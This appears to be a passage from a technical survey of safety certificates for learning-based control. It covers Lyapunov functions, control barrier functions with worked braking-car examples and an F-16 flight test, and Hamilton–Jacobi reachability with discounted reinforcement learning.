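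A third learner had both the two safe controllers and the two constant torques. During training it chose one action in ten at random. This guaranteed that it would eventually reach the goal, by a second theorem that requires only a fixed chance of descent at each step. In test trials, without the random choices, it sometimes repeated the same action for ever and never reached the goal. The safe controllers still helped early on. This learner reached the goal in 96 per cent of its first ten test trials, compared with 82 per cent for a fourth learner that had only the constant torques. Only the learner restricted to the safe controllers reached the goal in every trial.

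Learning only makes the swing faster here. The guarantee is as strong as in control theory, but it comes entirely from the engineer, who must know the equations and the state exactly and must already have a Lyapunov function and working controllers.

### Enlarging a region from inside

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) let the system learn part of its own dynamics. They write the next state as the prediction of a known, imperfect model plus an unknown error, and estimate the error with a Gaussian process. This statistical model gives a prediction and a margin of uncertainty for every input, even untried ones. The margin widens with distance from past measurements.

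The algorithm starts with a Lyapunov function v and a controller that is stable in some small region. It then repeats these steps:

1. Adjust the policy to reduce the predicted long-run cost, with a penalty where v might fail to fall.
2. For each state x on a grid, compute the highest plausible value of v after the next step, and check that it is far enough below v(x).
3. Find the largest c for which every grid state with v ≤ c passes the check. Those states form the new safe region.
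4. Among the states and actions whose outcome will land inside the region even in the worst plausible case, choose the one with the most uncertain outcome. Drive there with the current policy, try the action and measure the result.
5. Update the Gaussian process.

The check in step 2 is

v(μ) + L_v β σ < v(x) − L_Δ τ.

μ is the predicted next state, σ is its uncertainty, and β is the number of σ's the designer allows for. L_v limits how steeply v can change. The last term covers the states between grid points. In it, τ is the grid spacing and L_Δ limits how much the change in v can differ between neighbouring states. If v(x) is 1.00, v(μ) is 0.90, the allowance for uncertainty is 0.05 and the grid margin is 0.03, the state passes, because 0.95 is below 0.97. With an allowance of 0.09, it fails until nearby measurements reduce the uncertainty enough.

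Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, the estimated region lies inside the true region of attraction and no experiment takes the system out of it. They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover beyond a certain angle. In the starting model, they used too low a mass for the pendulum and left out friction, so the first controller pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the region had grown considerably, a neural network policy performed much better than the first controller, and the pendulum had never fallen.

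The proof requires the designer to know how smooth the dynamics are, rather than the exact dynamics. The designer needs Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the dynamics and the policy can change from one state to the next, and a bound on the size and roughness of the model's error. Data can't confirm these bounds, though they can refute them. For example, a road's grip drops suddenly at a patch of ice, and measurements on either side of the patch would not reveal the drop. The proof also requires the controller to observe the full state.

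The practical version weakened the guarantee further. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 because its theoretical value made the uncertainty so wide that learning was slow. The high-probability guarantee then applies to each state separately, not to all of them together. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 10,000 grid states, and a system with six needs a trillion.

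*Scalable synthesis of safety certificates from data with application to learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2017) handles larger systems by restricting the safe set to an ellipsoid and the backup controller to a linear rule, and demonstrates the approach on a convoy of cars. A small example in the paper shows how data can improve on a worst-case bound. A system obeys dx/dt = x + d(x) + u, where x must stay between −2 and 2, the input u is limited to the same range, and the designer does not know that d(x) is −x³. If the designer assumes only that d lies between −8 and 8, no state is safe, because the input is too weak to cancel d = 8. But a measurement at x = 2 gives d = −8, so without any input x changes there at the rate 2 − 8 = −6, back into the permitted range. The same holds in reverse at x = −2, so the whole range is safe without any control.

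### The same name for a cost budget

A year later the name took on another meaning. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked with constrained Markov decision processes, where safety means that the expected total cost stays within a limit d₀. Their Lyapunov function L is never negative, has a value of at most d₀ at the starting state, and satisfies

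d(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x),

where d(x) is the cost in state x and x′ is the next state. L works like a budget. On average, each step reduces it by at least the cost of that step. Since the budget starts at d₀ or less and can't go below zero, the expected total cost is at most d₀.

The reinforcement learning version drops two requirements of the original definition. L has to fall only where the system incurs a cost, so a policy that never settles can still meet the condition if it incurs no cost. L also has to fall only on average. Suppose a policy crashes a car on one trip in ten, and let L be the probability of a crash from each state. L is then 0.1 at the start and 1 in states where a crash is certain. This L satisfies the definition for a limit of 0.1, so it certifies a policy that regularly enters those states. The definition rules out crashes only when the limit is zero.

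The method keeps control theory's idea of replacing a condition on whole paths with a condition on single steps. Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that meets the limit and spread its unused budget over the trip. If the limit is 5 and the baseline hits one obstacle on average during a 40-step trip, each step gets an extra allowance of 0.1. They compute L from the baseline's costs plus this allowance, then look for the best policy that satisfies the inequality in every state. The resulting policy also meets the limit, so it becomes the next baseline.

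They tested this on a map of 25 by 25 squares, where a vehicle had to reach a destination quickly and could pass through obstacles. Each pass counted 1 toward a limit, which was 5 in the standard setting. With a known model, the method stayed within the limit at every density of obstacles, while the Lagrangian method began to exceed it as obstacles became denser. Versions that learned without a model started from random policies, which may exceed the limit. In the experiments, once these versions found a policy within the limit, all their later policies stayed within it. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it assumes exact values and these versions estimate L with neural networks. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extended the approach to continuous actions.

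The name "Lyapunov function" is defensible here because, as Chow and colleagues note, other fields already used Lyapunov functions for abstract quantities, such as the long-run performance of a random process. But a reader who knows the term from control theory could easily take "Lyapunov-based safety" to mean that a vehicle never hits an obstacle.

### Neural networks as certificates

No general method exists for finding a Lyapunov function in the original sense. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a test case with only two equations, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂. The system is stable, but it has no polynomial Lyapunov function over the whole plane. Neural networks can represent a much wider range of shapes, so researchers began to train them as Lyapunov functions.

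*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) divides the work between a learner and a falsifier. The learner adjusts a controller and a network V to minimise the "Lyapunov risk", a measure of how badly V violates the conditions on a sample of states. The falsifier, a solver called dReal, then searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the sample and trains again. If it proves that no such state exists, V is a certificate. Because dReal works to a small tolerance, it can raise false alarms, but it does not miss real violations. The search has to leave out a small area near the target, where V and its rate of change both approach zero. According to *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025), the method enlarged the proved region by 600 per cent in some cases, compared with a standard linear design.

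Later groups found problems with the method. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that it struggled beyond two state variables and cites errors and difficulties in reproducing it. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that the controller did not hold the system still at the target, so the claim that the system converges there is unsound.

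The solver takes the most computation of any part of the loop, but a low loss on sampled states can't replace it, because V can violate the conditions between samples. A million sample states give 1,000 values per variable in a system with two variables, but only ten in a system with six. Li and colleagues distinguish a formal proof over the whole region, a search that finds no counterexamples, and a set of simulated paths that all converge. When they left out the counterexample stage while training a controller to balance a pole on a cart, the controller passed the simulation test and failed the other two in every run.

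A counterexample shows that V is not a valid certificate, but the system may still be stable. Yarbrough and colleagues illustrate this with a small network for their two-equation system. V violates the conditions in ten of its sixteen regions, yet the system converges.

Proving the conditions everywhere requires a method that handles infinitely many states at once. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) used mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method that either certifies a region or returns a counterexample but requires dynamics made of linear pieces. Yang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a box of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to tell whether the conditions hold, it splits the box and tries again. To reduce computation during training, they searched for counterexamples by following gradients, which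 is fast but can miss some, and ran the full verification once at the end instead of in each round.

Most of this work assumes that the controller knows the true state. The same paper dropped that assumption and considered output feedback, where the controller receives only measurements. Yang and colleagues trained a second network, an observer, to estimate the state from the measurements. They proved stability for the state and the estimation error together, which doubles the number of variables. In one test, a drone moving in a vertical plane had to hold its height using six lidar beams, which measure distance with light. The system had eight variables, half of them estimation errors, and verification took 8.9 hours. The only uncertainty was in the starting conditions, so the proof does not cover gusts or noisy beams.

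### The largest verified systems

Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a Lyapunov function V built from a ReLU network, a common type of neural network, is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but proving that none exists can take time exponential in the size of the problem. Their verifier divides the network into regions where it is linear, so it can prove that V is positive in a region by checking only the corners. V also has a constant slope in each region, so the verifier only has to bound the dynamics to prove that V falls.

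| System | State variables | Evidence | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic on a network, no controller | 10 | Proof of stability, 77 seconds | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Drone in a plane with lidar, learned controller and observer | 8 | Proof of stability, 8.9 hours | Yang and colleagues |
| Drone in a plane, learned controller, continuous time | 6 | Proof that it never leaves one region, 58 hours | Li and colleagues |
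| Two-joint robot arm, learned controller | 4 | Proof of stability, 53 minutes | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Drone in three dimensions, learned controller | 12 | Over a million simulated paths, all convergent | Li and colleagues |

The number of variables is only a rough guide to difficulty. The robot arm has fewer than half as many variables as the epidemic but took 40 times as long, because its dynamics are more complicated and include a neural network. Yang and colleagues also treated time as discrete steps, which are easier to verify than continuous time.

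For the drone in three dimensions, a million convergent paths imply, at 95 per cent confidence, that at most about three starts in a million fail to converge. This is strong evidence about the controller for starts drawn in the same way, but not proof, and longer searches often still found states where V does not decrease.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the missing disturbances by verifying functions for six systems under disturbances with a known bound, but warns that the computation needed for verification grows rapidly with the number of variables. Accurate dynamics are a separate difficulty. The stability benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of the planar drone with a small neural network trained to imitate it. A proof about the network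 holds for the drone only if somebody also bounds the difference between them.

*SCORE* (2026) certified the system with the most variables, 500. Its certificate is statistical, based on a guided random search for violations. The system was also linear, and engineers can determine a linear system's stability directly from the eigenvalues of its matrix. The test therefore shows that the computation scales, but not that the search would find violations in a nonlinear system of that size.

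## Barrier functions on robots

A barrier function certifies only that a system stays in its safe set. This is enough for safety, which doesn't require proof that the system settles at a target, as a Lyapunov function provides. Engineers first used barrier functions to check finished designs, but now use them mostly as filters that correct a robot's actions while it runs.

### From checking a design to choosing an action

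Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, wanted to prove that a system never reaches an unsafe region without computing everywhere it could go. Their barrier certificate is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is above zero in every unsafe state.
- B is at or below zero in every starting state.
- Wherever B is zero, it does not increase, whatever the permitted disturbance.

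B would have to rise through zero on any path from a starting state to an unsafe one, which the third condition is meant to prevent. Strictly, the slope of B must also be nonzero where B crosses zero. For example, if x grows steadily and B = x³, the slope of B is zero at x = 0, so B meets the third condition there, but x still passes through zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) note in *Control Barrier Functions* that a well-known later theorem also left out this requirement.

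To find a certificate, Prajna and Jadbabaie assumed that the dynamics and B are polynomials and searched for a B whose conditions can be written as sums of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², which shows that it is never negative without checking each point. The search is simplest if B is required not to increase anywhere, rather than only where it is zero, but fewer functions meet that stricter condition.

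Such a certificate applies to a system whose controller is already fixed. In 2007 Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer extended the idea to systems whose actions can still be chosen, and introduced the term "control barrier function". If h = −B, so that h is positive on the safe side, their condition in effect requires an action that keeps h from falling. This condition is too strict away from the boundary. For the car, h = g − v²/10 changes at the rate −v + vb/5, where b is the braking, so a moving car would have to brake fully even a kilometre from the wall.

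A 2014 conference paper by Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada relaxed the condition, using a function that grows to infinity at the boundary. Infinite values are awkward for an on-board computer, so Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, also developed a version that falls to zero there. In this version, h is a control barrier function if in every state some available action satisfies

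dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh. The margin h may then shrink, but only in proportion to what is left. With γ = 1 per second, a margin of 10 m is still at least 3.7 m after one second and 1.4 m after two, and it never reaches zero. At the boundary, where h = 0, the condition is the same as Nagumo's. Ames, Xu and colleagues proved that, for bounded sets and under mild assumptions, the relaxed condition is also necessary: if a controller keeps the system in the set, h satisfies the condition for some α.

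### The smallest change to an action

The condition leaves a range of permitted actions in each state. A filter picks the one closest to what the driver, pilot or learned policy proposed:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

This is a quadratic program, meaning that the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraint is linear in the action u. The constraint is linear if the action enters the dynamics linearly, as a force does. Computers solve such programs quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues cite related controllers that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

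Suppose the car is 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s² and γ = 1 per second. Then h = 50 − 400/10 = 10, and the condition is −20 + 4b ≥ −10, so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If the driver brakes at 1 m/s², the filter raises this to 2.5. If the driver brakes at 3, the filter changes nothing. In general the least permitted braking is 5(1 − γh/v), which at 20 m/s gives:

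| Gap | h | Least braking, γ = 1 | Least braking, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m | None | None |
| 50 m | 10 m | 2.5 m/s² | None |
| 45 m | 5 m | 3.75 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | −10 m | 7.5 m/s² (impossible) | 10 m/s² (impossible) |

With a larger γ, the filter gives the driver more freedom and brakes later and harder. With either value, it never has to brake harder than 5 m/s² while h is at or above zero, so h is a valid barrier function for these brakes.

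The last row shows a limit to an advantage that Ames, Coogan and colleagues claim for the method, which is that the condition drives the system back into the safe set if noise or a modelling error pushes it slightly outside. This works only if the condition can also be met outside the set, and a car that is already too close to stop has no action that meets it.

The same program can include a goal. In adaptive cruise control, the car should hold a chosen speed but must keep its distance from the car in front. Ames, Xu and colleagues made the distance a hard constraint and the speed a soft one, which the program may violate with a penalty. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) point out in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* that a robot with such a controller can get stuck when no safe direction leads closer to the goal.

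### Why distance alone fails

A simpler barrier function, the gap itself (h = g), can fail to stop the car in time, even though the gap is what must stay non-negative. The gap changes at the rate −v, which doesn't contain the braking, so the condition becomes v ≤ γg, and the driver can't change whether it holds at a given moment. At 20 m/s with γ = 1, the condition holds until the car is 20 m from the wall, so the filter does nothing until then. Even full braking from that point leaves the car hitting the wall at 14 m/s.

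Control engineers say that the gap has relative degree two, because they have to differentiate it twice before the action appears. This is typical of robots, whose motors set forces while the obstacles limit positions. An exponential control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues describe, deals with it by constraining the second derivative:

d²h/dt² ≥ −k₁h − k₂ dh/dt.

In simulation, they used this to keep a two-legged robot's feet on stepping stones. For the car, the second derivative of the gap is b, so with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2 the condition is b ≥ 2v − g. The filter now reacts to speed and starts to brake at 40 m. But if the driver does no more than the filter requires, the car must brake at 7.4 m/s² a second later, which it can't do. With k₁ = 0.25 and k₂ = 1, the filter starts at 80 m when the car is travelling at 20 m/s, and the peak is 3.7 m/s², which the car can manage.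 At 40 m/s, the peak is 7.4 m/s² again. Ames, Xu and colleagues warned that a related construction of theirs may fail when the actions have limits, and called the design of barrier functions for that case an open question.

Their cruise-control example had the same problem, although its barrier function included speed. They began with the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. In simulation, the car kept this distance from a slower car but braked harder than passengers would find comfortable, because nothing in the program limited the force. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s with exactly the minimum gap would have to brake at 11 m/s² to keep to the rule. Ames, Xu and colleagues then derived barrier functions that take the force limits into account. For lane keeping, where the car may be at most 0.9 m off centre, their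 barrier function had the same form as the braking car's. It was the distance left to that limit minus the square of the sideways speed divided by twice the maximum sideways acceleration.

An engineer who has no formula for a barrier function can build one from a backup manoeuvre. Its value in a given state is the smallest margin that would occur if the system carried out the manoeuvre from there. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking and the margin is the gap, which gives g − v²/10 again. For a more complicated machine, a computer can simulate the manoeuvre. A quadratic program also requires the rate at which the result changes with each state variable, and Ames, Coogan and colleagues note that calculating these rates becomes computationally demanding as the number of variables grows.

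### An F-16 with a hostile pilot

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoided that expense on a full-size aircraft. Their barrier function comes from a simulated backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. Instead of solving a quadratic program, their filter mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh) while h ≥ 0.

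Far from the limits, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the boundary, λ is one and the aircraft flies the turn, which is known to keep it in the safe set. The filter needed a model of the aircraft, written limits and a backup manoeuvre that works. The model had eight state variables, treated the aircraft as a point and left out wind.

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested the filter on a modified F-16 over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Pilots tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor at 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. The team reports success on all 14 test points and believes this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. In earlier outdoor tests, a small drone with the same kind of filter,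 flying at over 100 km/h, stopped before reaching a virtual fence.

In one of the F-16 tests, the load on the pilot was supposed to stay between 0.2 and 4 times normal gravity, but the measured load went past these limits by fractions of one gravity. In the model, the load follows the command with a simple lag and can't overshoot, so limiting the command should have been enough. Singletary and colleagues attribute the excess to the delay between command and response. The pilot had asked for loads much further outside the limits, and the researchers count the test as a success. However, the state left the permitted set, which makes the result unsafe by the definition in their own paper.

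### Barriers for an imperfect model

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to systems whose dynamics differ from the model. If the designer can bound the difference, the filter can enforce the barrier condition for the worst case within that bound.

The worn pads may reduce the car's braking by up to 1 m/s². To allow for this, the filter has to add 1 m/s² to the braking it requires and also use the smaller safe set for worn pads, g ≥ v²/8. If it kept the original set, it would require 6 m/s² at the boundary, but the brakes only take commands of up to 5. With h = g − v²/8, the minimum permitted braking command is 1 + 4(1 − γh/v). At 20 m/s and γ = 1, this is 3 m/s² at 60 m and 5 m/s² at 50 m, the boundary of the smaller set, so the brakes can always meet the requirement, even in the worst case.

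If the disturbances are random, a designer can accept a limit on the probability of failure instead of a guarantee against it. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007) shows how to compute an upper bound on the probability that a system ever reaches the unsafe set.

Other researchers learn the error from data, so that the filter need not be designed for the worst case everywhere. The unknown part of the dynamics adds a term to dh/dt, and they need to learn only this term, a single number for each state and action, rather than the whole model. Dawson and colleagues report that Choi, Castañeda and co-workers did this for a simulated walking robot with 14 state variables, which adapted when they changed the mass and inertia of its limbs. Taylor and colleagues did the same for a simulated Segway. Both groups started from a barrier function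 for the nominal model, so learning improved the estimate of dh/dt but did not supply the safe set.

Errors in the measured state also require a stricter condition. According to Dawson and colleagues, Dean and co-workers derive one from a bound on the measurement error. Dawson and colleagues knew of no published method in 2022 for learning barrier functions that meet it.

### Learning the barrier function

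A barrier filter lets a reinforcement learner explore without first having to crash to learn what is dangerous. In 2019 Richard Cheng and colleagues put such a filter around a learner and also learned a model of the dynamics. But Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* that such work usually assumes a valid certificate is already available. Finding one is the hard part for complicated machines. Dawson and colleagues report that the sum-of-squares method fails numerically on a realistic car model with seven state variables.

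In 2020 Alexander Robey and colleagues learned barrier functions from expert demonstrations. If a recorded drive ends with the car parked short of the wall, every state along the way must have been safe, because the driver avoided a crash from there. The recording provides no such evidence about states the driver never entered, including, if the driver was careful, those near the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

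Ma and colleagues started with neither a controller nor a valid certificate. They used an index φ that is high in dangerous states and required every step to reduce it if it was above zero and to keep it below zero otherwise. Training adjusts three things at different speeds:

1. The policy changes fastest. It learns to earn reward, with a penalty for steps that break the requirement.
2. The weight of the penalty changes more slowly. Each state has its own weight, which grows where the policy keeps breaking the requirement.
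3. The index φ changes slowest. It shifts so that fewer states remain in which no action can meet the requirement.

The separate weights are an important difference from Lagrangian methods for expected cost, which use one weight for the average over all states. Ma and colleagues proved that the three parts converge to a local optimum under standard assumptions about learning rates.

They tested the method on simulated robots in Safety Gym, with five training runs per environment. In the four environments they present in detail, only their method produced policies with no violations, not counting violations during training. Constrained Policy Optimization and two Lagrangian methods, all with a cost limit of zero, produced policies with violations in all four. Of the indices they tried, one based only on distance had the worst safety record, for the reason the car illustrates. An index they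 designed by hand failed when the obstacles were large.

Ma and colleagues describe the method as free of prior knowledge about control laws and valid certificates, but they did supply the formula for the index:

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k·(rate of change of d),

where d is the distance to the obstacle and d_min the smallest distance allowed. Training sets only the three numbers σ, n and k. The designer had already decided that distance and approach speed matter, and made sure that the robot could measure both.

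A fixed formula can also make the robot too cautious. With n = 1, the safe set for the car has the form g ≥ kv plus a constant. At the boundary, the car must brake at v/k or more. If its brakes can deliver at most 5 m/s², k must be at least 4 for speeds up to 20 m/s. The car must then stay at least 80 m from the wall at 20 m/s, which is twice its braking distance. Ma and colleagues found the same effect when they compared their learned safe sets with the largest possible ones, computed numerically. The learned sets excluded the doomed states but also some safe ones.

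*Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2022) added a penalty that keeps the index φ from growing larger than necessary. In a simulation of one aircraft avoiding another, the new index ruled out a smaller region than before and still covered every truly unsafe state. A hand-designed index ruled out even less but missed some unsafe states. In exchange for the improvement, Zheng and colleagues gave up the proof of convergence.

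Learned barrier functions have also run on real robots. Dawson and colleagues describe a wheeled robot whose barrier function uses lidar readings, so the robot needs no map. They trained the barrier function in one simulated room, then drove the robot through rooms it had not encountered. When someone threw an obstacle into its path in the laboratory, the robot avoided it. The researchers built in the assumption that danger depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle, and they used an approximate model of how the lidar readings change as the robot moves. A single demonstration gives little information about how often the method fails.

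### What samples can establish

Researchers train neural barrier functions much as they train neural Lyapunov functions, by reducing violations of the required conditions at sampled states. One of Dawson and colleagues' examples is a spacecraft that has to stay within a certain range of another without colliding. They train on 100,000 states, each with six variables. They caution that even finding no violations among the samples is only statistical evidence that the conditions hold elsewhere.

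If the designer can bound how fast the conditions change from state to state, checking them on a fine enough grid can prove that they hold everywhere, as in Berkenkamp and colleagues' work on Lyapunov functions. Without such a bound, random samples support only a claim about the proportion of states that fail.

That proportion can mislead, because a robot does not visit states at random. When a policy steers the robot towards an obstacle, the filter keeps it near the boundary of the safe set for long periods. The boundary is a tiny part of the state space, so a barrier function could be wrong along much of it and still pass the test at nearly every randomly chosen state.

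Dawson and colleagues favour learned certificates but list the main objections to them. Nobody can predict how much data a certificate will need, and the available bounds on its errors tend to be loose. In 2022, exact verification was also limited to networks of about a hundred neurons or fewer. Verifiers have improved since, as the drone proofs for Lyapunov functions show. Dawson and colleagues also cite a proof by Boffi and colleagues that the region where a learned certificate fails shrinks to nothing as the training set grows. The proof covers only systems already known to be stable, and it doesn't give the size of the region for a given training set.

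They also reply that a certificate can be useful without a proof. It can help train a policy, and while the robot is running, a monitor can check whether h is falling faster than the condition allows. If it is, the robot switches to a fail-safe mode.

However, the alarm may come too late. Suppose training produces h = g − v²/20 for the car, as if its brakes were twice as strong as they are. With γ = 1 and the car moving at 20 m/s, the filter starts to brake gently 40 m from the wall, and at first h falls no faster than the condition allows. The condition fails only when the brakes reach their limit of 5 m/s², about 24 m from the wall. The car is then still moving at nearly 18 m/s and needs 31 m to stop. Even with full braking, its only fail-safe, it hits the wall at about 8 m/s.

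## Reachability analysis, from aircraft to camera images

A barrier filter needs a function h that correctly separates safe states from those where failure is unavoidable, and for most machines nobody knows a formula for h. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes such a function. It starts from the dynamics, the failure set and a bound on the disturbances, and works backwards to find every state from which failure can no longer be avoided. The remaining states form the largest safe set. Researchers have since adapted the method to robots that see only through cameras, but each adaptation lost part of the original guarantee.

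### A game against the disturbance

In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* (2000), Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry treated safety as a game between a controller that tries to keep the system out of the failure set and a disturbance that tries to force it in. A state is safe if the controller can win from there whatever the disturbance does. Their examples were aircraft that must keep apart, an autopilot that must keep an aircraft within its flight limits, and cars on an automated highway.

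A game that is simply won or lost is awkward to compute, so engineers give each state a margin ℓ(s), which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. For the braking car, the margin is the gap to the wall. The safety value function V(s) is the smallest margin that will ever occur from state s if both players do their best. If V(s) is negative, the disturbance can force a failure. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe this as turning a "game of kind" into a "game of degree". In discrete time, the value function satisfies

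V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ min_w V(f(s, a, w))},

where a is the action, w the disturbance and f the dynamics. The closest approach to failure is either the present margin or the closest approach from the next state on, whichever is smaller. A computer can start with V = ℓ and apply the right-hand side to every state again and again. Each pass extends the analysis one step further into the future, until the values stop changing. In continuous time, the rule becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton–Jacobi type.

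For the car, the result is the barrier function from before, V = g − v²/10, or g − v²/8 if the brake pads may be worn. At 30 m and 20 m/s with good brakes, V is −10 because the car needs 40 m to stop, 10 m more than it has. The calculation also gives a backup controller, which always picks the action with the highest value. At the boundary, that action is full braking.

The disturbance has a small advantage in this game because it may react to the controller's present action, though not to future ones. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, chose this rule so that the unsafe set could be too large but never too small. They warn that the rule may be too pessimistic about quantities that are unknown but constant, since the game lets them jump between values in the most harmful way.

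### Two aircraft on crossing paths

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin tested their method on two aircraft at the same altitude. Each flies at a fixed speed and can only turn, up to a maximum rate. One aircraft tries to get within a set distance of the other, which tries to escape. Only three variables matter: two for the second aircraft's position relative to the first, and one for the difference in their headings.

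For two identical aircraft, game theory gives exact points on the boundary of the unsafe set. Mitchell and colleagues compared about 240,000 of these points with their computed boundary. The average error was less than 3 per cent of the spacing between grid points, and the largest was about one spacing. The errors can go in either direction, so even here the computed set is a very accurate approximation but not strictly a guarantee.

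They then applied the method to about 1,600 cases recorded by the air traffic control centre for northern California and Nevada. Controllers there had to keep aircraft more than five nautical miles apart. For each pair, the program checked whether either aircraft was in the other's unsafe set. It caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms, far fewer than one might expect from an analysis that assumes pilots are trying to collide, which real pilots don't do.

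### Why the grid stops at five or six variables

The computer stores a value of V at every point of a grid that covers the state space. With 100 points per variable and eight bytes per value, the three-variable aircraft problem takes 8 megabytes. Five variables take 80 gigabytes, and six take 8 terabytes. On a coarser grid with 50 points per variable, six variables take 125 gigabytes and seven take more than 6 terabytes. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues called four or five variables slow but feasible. Larger computers have since raised the limit only slightly.

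Some larger systems can be split into smaller ones. Bansal and colleagues report exact results for a ten-variable model of a quadrotor, or four-rotor drone, whose equations separate into weakly connected groups. A robot arm handling a soft bag can't be split this way.

### Learning on a flying robot

The analysis also needs a bound on the disturbances that is neither too wide nor too narrow. In *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes* (2014), Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues used a Gaussian process to learn about the unknown part of the dynamics from data. Berkenkamp and colleagues later used the same kind of statistical model with Lyapunov functions.

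In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac and Akametalu (2017) developed the approach into a filter that works with any learning algorithm. The filter overrides the learner when the computed safe set requires it or when new measurements cast doubt on the model behind that set. In their experiment, a real quadrotor learned to fly by reinforcement learning without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. When the researchers introduced a strong outside disturbance during a flight, the quadrotor retreated from it safely.

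This guarantee is partly worst-case and partly probabilistic. The controller can handle every disturbance within the learned bound, but the true disturbance lies within that bound only with some probability. The engineers still wrote down the failure set and a rough model, and the drone still measured its own state.

### A discount for safety

Reinforcement learning can avoid the grid by using a neural network to estimate V from sampled states. But it usually maximizes a sum of rewards, and a path that fails can still have a high sum. Margins of 10, 10, −1 and 10 add up to 29, but the path is unsafe because safety depends on the minimum margin, −1.

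The equation for the minimum has its own flaw as a basis for learning. If a car is parked 5 m from the wall, its next state is the same as its present one, so the equation becomes V = min{5, V}. The right answer, V = 5, satisfies this, but so does V = −100. A learner that started with −100 would never correct it.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

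V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′)},

where s′ is the next state. For the parked car, only V = 5 now satisfies the equation. In general, each round of updates over all states multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so the values converge from any starting guess. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction.

The discount also changes the answer. Suppose a system passes through three states with margins 3, 2 and −1, no action can alter its path, and the last state is a permanent failure. All three states then have a true value of −1. The discounted values, worked out from the last state back, are:

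| State | Margin | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second | 2 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7 | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2 |
| First | 3 | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.33 | 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.32 |

With a discount of γ = 0.9, the first state is correctly classified as lost. With γ = 0.6, it is wrongly classified as safe, and so is the second state, which is one step before the failure. The first state's value changes sign at about γ = 0.85.

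Discounting can make a doomed state look safe, but not the reverse, because it mixes in the present margin, which is never smaller than the minimum over the whole future. How much discounting is too much depends on the length of a time step. For the doomed car at 30 m, with ten steps a second, a discount factor of 0.9 gives a value of about +16, and 0.99 gives about −5.

*λ-Reachability* (2026) notes that the solution approaches the true value as γ approaches 1. Learning then becomes slow, because with γ = 0.9999 a round of updates may reduce the error by only 0.01%. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that converges without moving the boundary of the computed set.

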